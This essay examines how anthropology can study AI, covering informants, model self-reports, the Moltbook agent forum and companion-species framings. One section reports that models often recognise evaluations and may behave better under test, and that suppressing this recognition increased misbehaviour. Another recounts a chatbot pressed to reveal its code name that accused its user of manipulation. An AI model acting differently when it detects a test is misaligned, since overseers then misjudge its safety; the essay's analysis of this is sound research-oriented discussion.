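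Forsythe noticed that when the AI engineers she studied described their own work, they talked about solving problems and writing code, and left out the meetings, messages and teaching that took up much of their day. In the essays collected in *Studying Those Who Study Us*, she connects this habit with what they counted as knowledge. They looked for explicit rules that a specialist could state, and overlooked what people learn by living and working with others. Their programs tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", performing well on familiar cases and failing absurdly on slightly different ones. A medical program without a rule that men don't become pregnant might ask a man about his pregnancy. The engineers saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their assumptions about knowledge also contributed to it.

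She later worked on a program that explained migraine to patients. Its designers had relied mainly on what doctors thought patients should know. People with a new diagnosis often fear that they have a brain tumour, but the program did little to address this fear.

Engineers have to leave something out of any program, so it is fair to criticize an omission only if it makes the program worse. That criticism is fair for the migraine program, which failed to answer a question its users cared about. It is less clear that a better description of the engineers' own meetings would have improved anything they built.

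Engineers who train models on large amounts of data no longer have to write down every rule, but they still have to collect the data. In *'Everything is a signal'* (2026), the anthropologist Beth Semel describes researchers who develop AI to detect mental distress in people's voices, using the voice as a way to listen to the brain. The researchers have to recruit volunteers and get them to talk, and researchers and volunteers often have different ideas of what the talk is for. A volunteer might sound flat because she is depressed, or because she is reading a dull passage to a stranger. Semel found that these researchers treated the social side of language as fundamental to their work, unlike the engineers Forsythe had studied.

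Anthropologists employed by technology companies can have trouble reporting what they find. *AI and Business Anthropology* (Artz and Gamwell 2026) summarises an essay by Melissa Vogel, who studied why few of a company's roughly 13,000 engineers used its AI coding assistant. Only the most junior engineers found it useful, while experienced ones compared its work to an intern's. Vogel then had to report this to senior managers who expected good news. Coding tools have improved so quickly that her finding about usefulness may already be out of date, but researchers whose employers are committed to a product will still face the same difficulty.

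### "Why don't you pick it yourself?"

*Domesticating robots, domesticating language* (Buono 2026) describes a Japanese robotics laboratory whose director announced in April 2023 that language models were about to transform its work. A doctoral student, Akahori, connected a wheeled robot to OpenAI's GPT-4. The robot had already learned where household objects were likely to be, and GPT-4 turned spoken requests into plans for fetching them. Akahori tested the system in a room divided by Styrofoam partitions into a mock kitchen, bathroom and other areas.

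When Akahori asked for candies, the robot went to the kitchen and brought some back. When he asked for snacks, it went to a bowl of fruit, which delighted everyone. He said language models excited him because they were open to such surprising interpretations. Then he asked for a coffee mug, and the robot replied, "Why don't you pick it yourself?" People laughed and joked about a robot apocalypse. After Akahori restarted the system, the robot never refused again, and he concluded that "some noise" had made it hallucinate.

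Buono objects that the engineers admired the robot's openness only when it was trying to be useful. They had decided beforehand what would count as a meaningful reply, and discarded one that didn't fit. He calls this hylomorphism, after Aristotle's idea that form gives shape to matter, because they treated the robot's words as raw material that got its meaning from their standards. An assistant professor agreed with him that the discarded reply made sense, since the people may have been standing closer to the mug than the robot was. Buono takes no position on whether a language model can reason in this way.

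In Geertz's terms, the engineers classed the remark as a twitch, and Buono wanted to allow that it might have been a wink. It could also have been neither, because people often answer such requests with "get it yourself", and a model trained on their writing may occasionally produce the same answer without malfunctioning or objecting to the work.

The engineers could have tested this by repeating the request a hundred times with the mug near the person and a hundred times with it near the robot. If the robot refused more often when the mug was near the person, the refusal would be a response to the situation, not noise. If it refused about once in a hundred times wherever the mug was, Akahori's explanation would be more plausible. Buono is right that the engineers dismissed the remark without explaining it, but a single remark is too little evidence for an alternative explanation.

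The robot also depended heavily on the people around it, who set it up, fixed its problems and restarted it. Cearns cites a similar observation from Suchman's later work, that robots that seem to act on their own look much less independent in storage or under repair.

### Could a language model be an informant?

Some researchers hope that AI can stand in for the people ethnographers interview. In *Artificial Agencies in Research*, Micalizzi (2026) lists "key informant" among the roles proposed for AI, a source of detailed, "insider-like" knowledge about a group's organisation, values and practices. A human informant has also lived the life she describes, and she has a position in a community, a stake in what she says, and a past the ethnographer can ask about again later.

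Experience is the most obvious thing a model lacks. Holliday (2026), in *Working with ChatGPT*, reports that when someone asks ChatGPT for an ethnographic description of an encounter between cultures, it uses exotic stereotypes and writes as if it had been there. When challenged, it gives an impressive and possibly correct explanation of why such descriptions are dangerous, but it still has no experience of the encounter.

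Human informants can make up experience too. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) set out to interview Americans who used chatbots to look after their mental health. Several participants confidently described using multiple services heavily, but their accounts seemed wrong. After nearly 25 minutes of questions, one man admitted that he rarely used chatbots for his mental health. According to Data & Society, he then talked candidly about how he and people like him use ChatGPT to take part in paid studies.

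A model working as an agent is in a much better position to describe its own work than a harvest festival, because it has something closer to first-hand knowledge of the work. If it has spent an hour repairing a program, a researcher can ask what it tried and compare its account with the record of its commands.

Malinowski knew his informants' families and neighbours, so he could consider why a person might see things a certain way. A language model has learned from millions of writers, and its answer about "the Trobriand view" may combine what missionaries, tourists, anthropologists and a few Trobrianders wrote. Malinowski refused to average his informants' accounts of the spirits. A model's answer may be even less useful than such an average, because it may give more weight to those who wrote the most.

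One way round this is to give the model a particular community's words. *Synthetic Interlocutors* (2024) describes chatbots that combine a language model with interview transcripts and field notes from three ethnographic projects. The paper suggests that talking to these chatbots could prolong the researchers' encounters in the field. They can remind an ethnographer of a remark she had forgotten, or suggest a connection between two interviews. But if nobody asked a fisherman about his debts, any answer the chatbot gives for him is a guess, and it may sound just like the answers based on his words.

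Informants also have something to gain or lose. Some Trobrianders were afraid to contradict Malinowski, and the man in the chatbot study wanted his payment. Such stakes can distort what people say, but they also give people reasons to know things, as a farmer knows which field floods. A model has no such stake in what it knows, but its training can still push its answers toward agreement, because people who rate answers often prefer it. An ethnographer who suggests an interpretation to a model should therefore give little weight to its agreement.

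Models are less consistent than human informants in some ways and more consistent in others. A model usually generates each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and a company may replace the model before the ethnographer returns. But a researcher who keeps a copy of an open model can ask it the same question a thousand times, each time in a new conversation, whereas a person would remember being asked before. If 700 of the answers are yes, the useful finding is the 70 per cent rate, not any single answer.

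### Asking a model about itself

Ethnographers check what people say about themselves against what they do. Researchers can check a model's account of itself in the same way, and they can also examine the internal activity that produced its answer.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of its internal activity estimated the total while another computed the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. An anthropologist's informant might similarly recite an official rule that nobody follows.

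Later that year Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated task, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In successful trials, it reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have guessed from its own words.

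*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, which Hahami, Jain and Sinha published in December 2025, found the same 20 per cent rate in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the model's performance collapsed when they reworded the question or asked it to pick the concept from a list. It did better at judging how strong the injection was, picking the right one of four levels up to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

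These results show that a model's reports about itself can depend on what is happening inside it, though often they don't. Developers have since released much stronger models, whose rates may be very different. A correct report also doesn't show that the model felt anything, since even a car's fuel gauge can be accurate without feeling anything.

### Knowing about the test

Malinowski lived in the village partly so that people would stop behaving differently around him, and the meerkat biologists hoped their animals would do the same. AI developers face a similar problem when they test whether a model behaves safely, because the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini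 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

The problem has continued with newer models. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and reported in its system card that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

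Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of the conversations it recognises as tests and in 1 per cent of all others. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.28 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) and underestimate the rate in ordinary conversations by more than two-thirds.

Staying longer does not help, because a model without stored memories starts each test as if it had never met the tester. Developers can make tests more realistic or study records of ordinary use. They can also alter a model's internal activity, which no ethnographer could do to the people they study. In 2025 Anthropic found and suppressed patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which suggests that recognising the tests had made the model look better behaved.

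A villager may behave well in front of a visitor to protect his reputation. A model's behavior could also change during a test even if it doesn't care what anyone thinks of it, since training may have taught it to respond differently to text that resembles a test. Its developers need to know how large the change is, whatever the cause.

### Cultural interpretability

Interpretability is the study of models' internal activity. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) propose combining it with linguistic anthropology to find out what models have learned about how people use language with each other. They are less interested in grammar than in "communicative competence", the ability to speak in a way that suits the culture and the occasion.

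One suggested line of research, relativity, concerns how languages and conversations differ between cultures. Some languages, for example, require speakers to indicate how they know what they are saying, so a chatbot using one would have to choose a form for things it had learned only from text. A second, variation, concerns the different ways people speak the same language and which of them a chatbot should use by default. A third, indexicality, concerns how a choice of words points to a relationship or an identity, as when someone's greeting shows whether they are talking to a friend or a judge.

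Their main example is Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. Roose typed without capital letters, which indicated a casual chat, and the chatbot put emojis in nearly every reply. When he asked for its internal code name, it apologised and said the name was confidential. English speakers expect an apology or a reason when someone refuses to answer. Roose was less polite by this standard and ignored several questions the chatbot asked about him.

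The chatbot twice listed destructive things it might do, and each time the list disappeared. Roose called this a safety override. Jones and colleagues compare it to repair, which is how people correct problems in conversation. When someone takes back a remark and the other person insists on hearing it, an argument often follows. When Roose pressed the chatbot to continue, it accused him of being manipulative.

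Roose thought the chatbot's later declaration of love was unprompted, but Jones and colleagues point out that he had spent the conversation asking for secrets and offering friendship. The chatbot also introduced the declaration as a person might, by asking if it could tell him a secret. When Roose accused it of "love-bombing", it replied that it wanted to "love-learn" him.

This reading makes the conversation seem much less random. But it is based on one famous transcript, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not inspect the model to check their explanation. The disappearing lists are weak evidence about what the model had learned, because a separate filter could have removed them. A researcher with access to a model could look for internal activity associated with politeness and suppress it. If the apologies disappeared while the model still answered factual questions correctly,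 that would be good evidence that it had learned something specific about politeness.

The example also concerns only American English. Kaluli speakers in Papua New Guinea like their talk to overlap, but chatbot users have to wait their turn. A model could describe Kaluli conversation in detail and still be unable to take part in it properly through a text box.

### A forum for AI agents

In January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened where AI agents could post while humans watched. Within days, agents seemed to be discussing their consciousness, complaining about humans and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. An ethnographer could study the forum much as she would any other, by recording which posts got replies, how jokes spread, and what happened to agents that broke the rules.

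An anthropologist studying Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, would first have to find out who was writing the posts. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the forum's roughly 1.5 million registered agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software behind many of the agents activated them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posted fairly regularly, and repeated prompting by its owner made the timing irregular. Li examined more than 90,000 posts from about 22,000 agents and identified the accounts that had started six widely noticed episodes. None of the six came from an agent that was clearly acting alone. Three came from accounts whose irregular timing suggested a human, and the evidence for the others was mixed or insufficient. Li also found that four accounts had written about a third of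 all the comments.

Timing is an imperfect guide to human influence. An owner can tell an agent to preach a religion and then leave it to post on schedule, and a post with irregular timing may contain nothing its owner wrote. Li's study is still strong evidence against treating the most famous posts as culture that arose spontaneously in a society of machines.

Even if every post had come from an agent acting alone, agreement between agents would be hard to interpret. Villagers who describe the same spirit may have learned about it from each other, and an ethnographer can try to trace how. But a thousand agents may all run on the same model, in which case their agreement could be more like one informant's answer repeated a thousand times. The ethnographer could describe Crustafarianism as a set of texts and exchanges, but she could not conclude that any agent believed in it.

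She could learn more by interviewing the owners and reading the instructions they had given. She could also set up a closed forum for agents running on several models, where no human could post. If religions kept appearing there without anyone asking for them, human prompting could not be the whole explanation, and she could trace each one to the post where it began.

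## Where these frameworks fail when applied to AI

Scholars developed ideas such as animism and companion species by studying how people relate to hills, bears and dogs, and anthropologists now apply these ideas to AI. A writer who calls a chatbot a companion species may be describing what its users do, recommending how people should treat it, or claiming to know what it is. Each use needs its own evidence, and an idea that describes users well may be useless for determining how people should treat the chatbot or what it is.

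A description of users succeeds if it fits and helps to predict what they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports research in which Spatola and colleagues showed people scenes of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. Among East Asian participants, people with stronger animistic beliefs attributed more thought to the robots but no more emotion. Among Western participants, people with stronger animistic beliefs attributed more emotion but no more thought. Animism therefore helps to predict how people see robots, but the research gives no evidence about whether robots think or feel, because the differences it found were between the people watching them.

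Cearns defends users who talk to AI as if it had intentions or feelings, arguing that this can be a practical way to find out what an unfamiliar thing can do. That is plausible for someone who types "try harder" and watches whether the answer improves, and the explanation would hold even if the program had no feelings.

Advice about how to treat a chatbot also depends on an assumption about who stands to gain or lose. Andrea's grief for her chatbot companion, Xander, gave the company a reason to warn users before an update, but it gave no reason to protect Xander for his own sake unless he could be harmed. Finding out whether he could requires studying the system, and Freire and colleagues recommend examining one capacity at a time because a system may remember and plan well without feeling anything.

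### Owned, and tuned to please

The company that runs a companion app decides how affectionate the companion is, what it costs and when to shut it down. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) point out that companies may make chatbots more human-like to keep people using them, while users and institutions bear the harm. They also summarise a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues in chatbots have a small positive effect on people's social responses, such as rapport and trust.

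In a 2023 article that Cearns summarises, Lucy Suchman questions whether "AI" is one thing, treating it as an umbrella term for very different activities, including mining minerals for chips, repairing machines, and finding statistical patterns in data. A critic could use this to accuse users of fetishism for crediting the chatbot with a power that comes from miners, engineers and data labellers.

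The accusation fits the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that seemed to play chess while a human chess master hid inside and chose the moves. A modern chess program also depends on the people who made it, but none of them chooses its moves, and it can beat them all. Their labour explains how the program came to exist and who deserves credit, but it doesn't show that the program does nothing. People who copy their AI companion to another company's platform before an update have not forgotten who made it.

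Nor does ownership show what the owned thing is like. People own dogs and have bred them for friendliness, and slaveholders owned human beings.

The objection is strongest against advice about how to treat AI. If a company persuades users that they owe an AI companion loyalty, it can charge them for that loyalty, for example by selling an upgrade that preserves the companion's memories. Therapists also charge for their help, but the rules of their profession forbid prolonging treatment just to collect fees. Before telling users what they owe a chatbot, a writer should find out who would profit if users followed the advice.

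### Built from human text

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents, and compare the models instead to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A market price compresses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number, losing most of the detail, and a language model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. The helpful character on the screen is a fiction, a successor to "Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". Their co-author, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, wrote on his own site that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information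 retrieval" (Shalizi 2025).

If they are right, an anthropologist who interviews a chatbot to learn about its inner life makes much the same mistake as someone who tries to interview the stock market.

The theory explains some of these models' faults. It predicts that they will do best in situations that are common in their training text and worst in rare ones. A chatbot's user may be dealing with thousands of other people, but the data are not a fair sample of humanity. In her short article *AI's anthropology problem* (2026), Cearns argues that AI systems often reflect and amplify the biases of the societies around them. In the United States, for example, many of the face-recognition databases that police use contain a disproportionate number of African American faces, and the software also misidentifies Black people more often.

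Learning from human text doesn't rule out having a mind, since children also learn much of what they know from other people. AI systems don't learn only by imitation, either. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes Move 37, a move in a game of Go that the program AlphaGo had learned to play through games against itself. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000. Language models also learn from problems with checkable answers. Farrell and his colleagues compared language models to library card catalogues, but that comparison doesn't account for AI systems proving theorems that nobody had proved before.

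Farrell and colleagues usefully describe an intelligent agent as one that perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. They saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but in March 2025 they thought all AI systems were very far from it. That judgement is out of date for perceiving, acting and revising. An AI agent repairing a program runs it, reads the error message, drops its first explanation and tries another. Setting goals is a harder case, because the agent chooses the intermediate steps but usually works towards an end that a person gave it.

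Farrell and Shalizi restated their view in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), calling it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" as a better description of current systems, meaning a system that pursues goals with some autonomy, though people design it and set its objectives.

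James Evans, another of the four, now takes quite a different view. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) still describe language models as compressed human communication, but they expect most of the minds in a future society to be "non-biological". They cite experiments on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. This working often reads like an argument between several speakers who question and correct each other. The arguing increased even though developers had rewarded the models only for right answers. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. The arguing therefore helps to produce the answers, though it remains an open question whether anything experiences it.

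Other writers go to the opposite extreme and treat AI as an alien mind. Grana-Behrens (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence. Alterity, Chameleon and Onto-Vision as a New Practice*, calls it an "alterity", something fundamentally other, and says anthropologists have underestimated how far it produces culture itself. But unlike an alien, a language model has learned from our books and conversations. A chatbot can discuss kings at length, whereas the sender of an interstellar message could not explain them to a recipient who had none. The model's internal workings may be much stranger. Farrell and Shalizi note that some of a model's internal patterns may not correspond to any human concept, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add 36 and 59 in the way it described. A model's writing can be familiar even when the process that produces it is foreign, so "cultural technology" and "alien mind" could both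 be partly right.

### A mind that makes itself

The Australian anthropologist Bruce Kapferer thinks that AI lacks something essential to human intelligence. His editorial in an early 2026 issue of *Anthropology Today*, quoted in McCarty's *anthropology of AI* (2026), draws on his fieldwork on Sinhalese healing rituals in Sri Lanka. Kapferer argues that these rituals show human intelligence to be autopoietic, or self-producing. Biologists coined the word for living cells, which continually make their own parts. Kapferer applies it to human intelligence because, he says, people's intelligence comes from taking part in things with their bodies, whereas AI only processes information. In the exorcisms he studied, performers drum, dance and make fun of demons through the night in front of the patient's family and neighbours. The ritual can change both the patient and how everyone there relates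 to the patient.

Unlike a bacterium, a language model does not produce itself in the biological sense. Evans and colleagues write that agents can now "renew and fork themselves", but an agent that starts a copy of itself doesn't make the chips or the electricity that the copy runs on. Still, a language model can do mathematics, so self-production is not necessary for every kind of intelligence. It may matter more for feeling. An organism has to keep itself alive, so food is good for it and poison is bad, and some philosophers think that feelings can only arise in something with needs like these. Others disagree, and the evidence from rituals and theorems doesn't settle the question.

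Kapferer's argument about ritual is stronger. A chatbot can supply the words of a healing ceremony at any hour, but it can't bring neighbours together for one. He allows that designers could combine AI with human participation, so that the gap between the two kinds of intelligence is "closed, though not crossed". The robot preacher at Kōdaiji in Kyoto gives some idea of how, because monks installed it in a temple where people gather. His criticism applies better to people who consult a chatbot alone than to families who argue over its advice together.

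### Promises to something that can be copied

A company can copy, alter or withdraw a model, so someone who makes a promise to a chatbot may not know whom they owe it to. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes a paper from a website for writing by AI agents, which claims that agents' minds are "rain, not river", meaning that each new instance follows the same pattern but inherits no memory of particular events. An agent or a human pretending to be one may have written the paper, but the description is fair for a model without stored memories.

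Suppose a man promises his AI companion an hour of conversation every evening, then copies the companion to a second platform as a backup. Both companions now have the promise in their records, and it isn't clear whether he owes one hour or two. Treating AIs as kin would make the problem worse. The Nayaka had to give whatever anyone asked for, which was manageable among fewer than 70 people, but an agent that could start a thousand copies of itself could make the same request a thousand times.

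People have obligations to partners without a single body or a fixed make-up. A borrower still owes her mortgage even if everyone at the bank has changed since she signed. Hindus worship the same god through statues in many temples. Evans and colleagues think societies of AI agents could rely on roles in a similar way, as a court does, where who the judge is matters less than whether the job is done properly. But the law would decide between two banks that both claimed the mortgage, while people have no established rule for deciding which of two copies of an AI inherits a promise, though they could make one.

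Some obligations don't depend on how long the other party will exist. It is wrong to torment a dog even if a vet is going to put it down tomorrow. If a chatbot could suffer, a company's plan to replace it next week would not excuse cruelty.

### A chatbot in Descola's table

Descola's table sorts beings by whether their inner lives and bodies resemble one's own. A chatbot can fit any of its four categories, depending on who is classifying it. A user who loves her companion chatbot may think it has feelings like hers in a very different body, which is animism. An engineer may think it obeys the same physical laws as she does but has no inner life, which is naturalism. Her colleague believes that brains and language models are both machines for making predictions, so he sees a likeness both inside and out. The table classes his view as totemism, together with the Nungar view of cockatoos, which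 is a rather absurd grouping. Finding the chatbot unlike us in every way is analogism.

They disagree partly because "interiority" covers so much. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista et al., 2018) quotes a fuller definition from Descola, which includes intentionality, subjectivity, feelings, and the capacity to react, to express oneself and to dream. These occur together in people, and the Makuna suppose that they do in animals too, but they do not all occur together in a chatbot. A chatbot reacts and expresses itself, often very well. Whether it has intentions depends on how much one requires of an intention, and nobody has shown that it feels anything. Whether its interiority is similar to a human's or different therefore depends on which part of interiority is being compared.

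An AI model's body is also hard to classify, because the same model may answer questions on a phone and direct a wheeled robot to a bowl of fruit. The first engineer could change her classification when someone connected the robot, even though the model had not changed.

The table is still useful because a researcher who knew where people placed a chatbot in it might be able to predict who would apologise to the chatbot and who would mourn it.

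### What Haraway said about dogs

Cearns calls AI a companion species because users and AI systems shape each other. Donna Haraway, who set out the idea in *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), meant something more demanding than mutual influence. Her publisher, Prickly Paradigm Press, summarises her view as being that dogs are not just there to think with but "here to live with".

Haraway objected to people who treat dogs as furry children. *Queering Multispecies Bonding* quotes her as writing, "Dogs are not about oneself." Many AI companions, however, are designed to be about their user. Sophia, the student who wanted a partner she could customise completely, could not have had that with a dog. A general assistant that tells a programmer her plan won't work is less about its user, though its developer has influenced how readily it disagrees.

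Donna Haraway thought possession should go both ways. Working Library's *companion species manifesto* quotes her remark "If I have a dog, my dog has a human". She was discussing the animal trainer Vicki Hearne, who connected possession with reciprocity and rights of access. A dog can insist on access by barking at the door until someone opens it. A companion app can send the first message of the day, but the company decides whether it does, and may simply want the user to return to the app.

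The Parr Center's *Life is Ruff* describes Haraway's view that the relationship between dogs and people is historical and constitutive, meaning that it helped make both what they are. Chatbots and their users have also shaped each other, but only for a few years, while dogs have lived with people for many thousands.

Cearns could reply that Haraway used the term "companion species" broadly. Haraway counted rice, bees and gut bacteria as companion species, and placed cyborgs, hybrids of organism and machine, in the same family. AI easily qualifies by that standard, but so does rice, so the label implies nothing about whether something can want a walk or refuse a jump, as a dog can. A writer who uses the term this broadly can't also use it to support a comparison between AI and dogs.

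The cyborg often suits AI better than companion species does. Cearns herself applies it to artificial limbs that algorithms help to adjust, and it would also suit an office worker who drafts every email with a language model. According to *After Species Meet* (2010), Haraway's shift from cyborgs to companion species promised an approach that was friendlier to living beings and less centred on technology. People who call chatbots companion species are applying the term to the machines she had moved away from.

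### A dog, a god and a chatbot

Comparisons like these are easier to judge when they specify which features they rely on. The table uses four conditions that matter in many of the relationships ethnographers have described. The entries for a god describe what worshippers typically believe.

| Condition | Dog | God | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared place:** both live with what happens there | Yes, the same house and streets | Often, as with a god of a particular sea or mountain | Hardly; the user is at home and the model runs in a distant data centre |
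| **Mutual obligation:** each can hold the other to account | Partly; the owner must feed it, and it learns rules but can't make promises | Yes; people owe offerings or obedience, and expect help in return | Weak; users may feel obliged, but have to take complaints to the company |
| **Independence:** it has aims the person did not choose | Yes, and it may refuse | Yes, and it may punish | Limited; it can surprise or refuse, but the company and the user can change it |
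| **Continuity:** it stays the same partner over time | Yes, until it dies | Yes, often for many generations | Uncertain; saved conversations may outlast the model, and copies can exist side by side |

The god does at least as well in the table as the dog, although a god's existence can't be checked the way a dog's can. The table therefore shows how well words like "companion" and "kin" fit a relationship, but gives little evidence about the other party's mind. The ranking also depends on which conditions are included. If the ability to discuss one's day were one of them, the chatbot would come first and the dog last.

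Engineers could change several of the chatbot's features. If a family lived for twenty years with a household robot that ran on one model, kept all its memories, and could not be altered from outside, it would remain the same partner and might well develop aims the family had not chosen. They would have much better reasons than with the chatbot to call it a member of the household, but they still would not know whether it felt anything.

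### Kinship and borrowing

Some Indigenous scholars and artists have proposed treating AI as kin. Lewis and colleagues did so in an essay replying to a manifesto by the technologist Joichi Ito, who they thought put too much emphasis on human flourishing. They wanted to bring AI into a "circle of relationships" that already includes animals, plants, wind and rocks, so that people would not treat it as a mere tool or a slave. They also stressed that there is no single Indigenous way of thinking, and that none of them spoke for their communities.

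Noelani Arista, drawing on Hawaiian thought, calls AI *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land. She suggests that people should treat AI as they would anything that feeds and supports them. Suzanne Kite, drawing on Lakota thought, describes the *huŋká*, a ceremony for making relatives. An ethnographer recorded that a man who wanted to take part should give away everything he owned. Kite also says that people cannot create spirits, which come from elsewhere, and that AI is partly made of materials from the earth, so anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the mines and the stones.

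Kite's proposal does not depend on AI being clever or lovable, and she sets aside the question of which beings are intelligent enough to deserve a relationship. Many of the duties she describes would apply to mining and manufacturing even if no model ever felt anything. But she also claims that non-humans have spirits, and a reader who doubts this will need another reason to follow her advice, such as the harm that mines do to people living near them.

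Early in 2018, the Plains Cree artist Archer Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner for friends, most of them Native and from several nations, at which he suggested accepting AIs as kin. Most of the guests opposed the idea, some vehemently. One later wrote to him that AI was already an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Pechawis also asked Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, who immediately considered what to call them. An AI younger than oneself would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. Goulet said he would accept one into his own circle, but pointed out that he would not treat a baby giraffe the same way as his baby grandchild.

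Pechawis feared AI escaping human control less than AI serving governments and corporations whose values had fostered genocide against Indigenous peoples. He expected Indigenous people to build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI, because they made up only about 5 per cent of Canada's population. He hoped instead that future conscious machines would learn Indigenous languages, which would make it easier to welcome the machines into Indigenous cultures. But machines can learn much of a language from text without being welcomed into its speakers' culture, as language models have since done.

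The Métis anthropologist Zoe Todd raised a different problem, with how other scholars take up such ideas. In *An Indigenous Feminist's take on the Ontological Turn* (2014), Todd recalls going to Edinburgh in February 2013, excited to hear Bruno Latour speak about the climate. What he said sounded much like things her Inuit friends had taught her. She waited for him to credit Indigenous thinkers, but he did not. Her subtitle calls ontology "just another word for colonialism", a play on the motion that anthropologists had debated in Manchester. The website Discard Studies, which reposted her essay, added that academics leave out the ethics that come with animism. If you say that everything is alive, it commented, you had "better act like it and mind your relations".

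Lewis and his co-authors largely escape this criticism, because they name the people they learned from and keep the obligations that go with kinship. It would apply to a company that advertised its chatbot as "kin" and ignored the mines. Todd's criticism is about credit and power, so it can't show whether a particular idea about AI is true. But scholars who follow her advice are likely to describe Indigenous thought more accurately, because in naming the people behind it they will find that those people disagree with one another. Pechawis, for example, called his guests' concerns valid but still concluded that the machines are kin.
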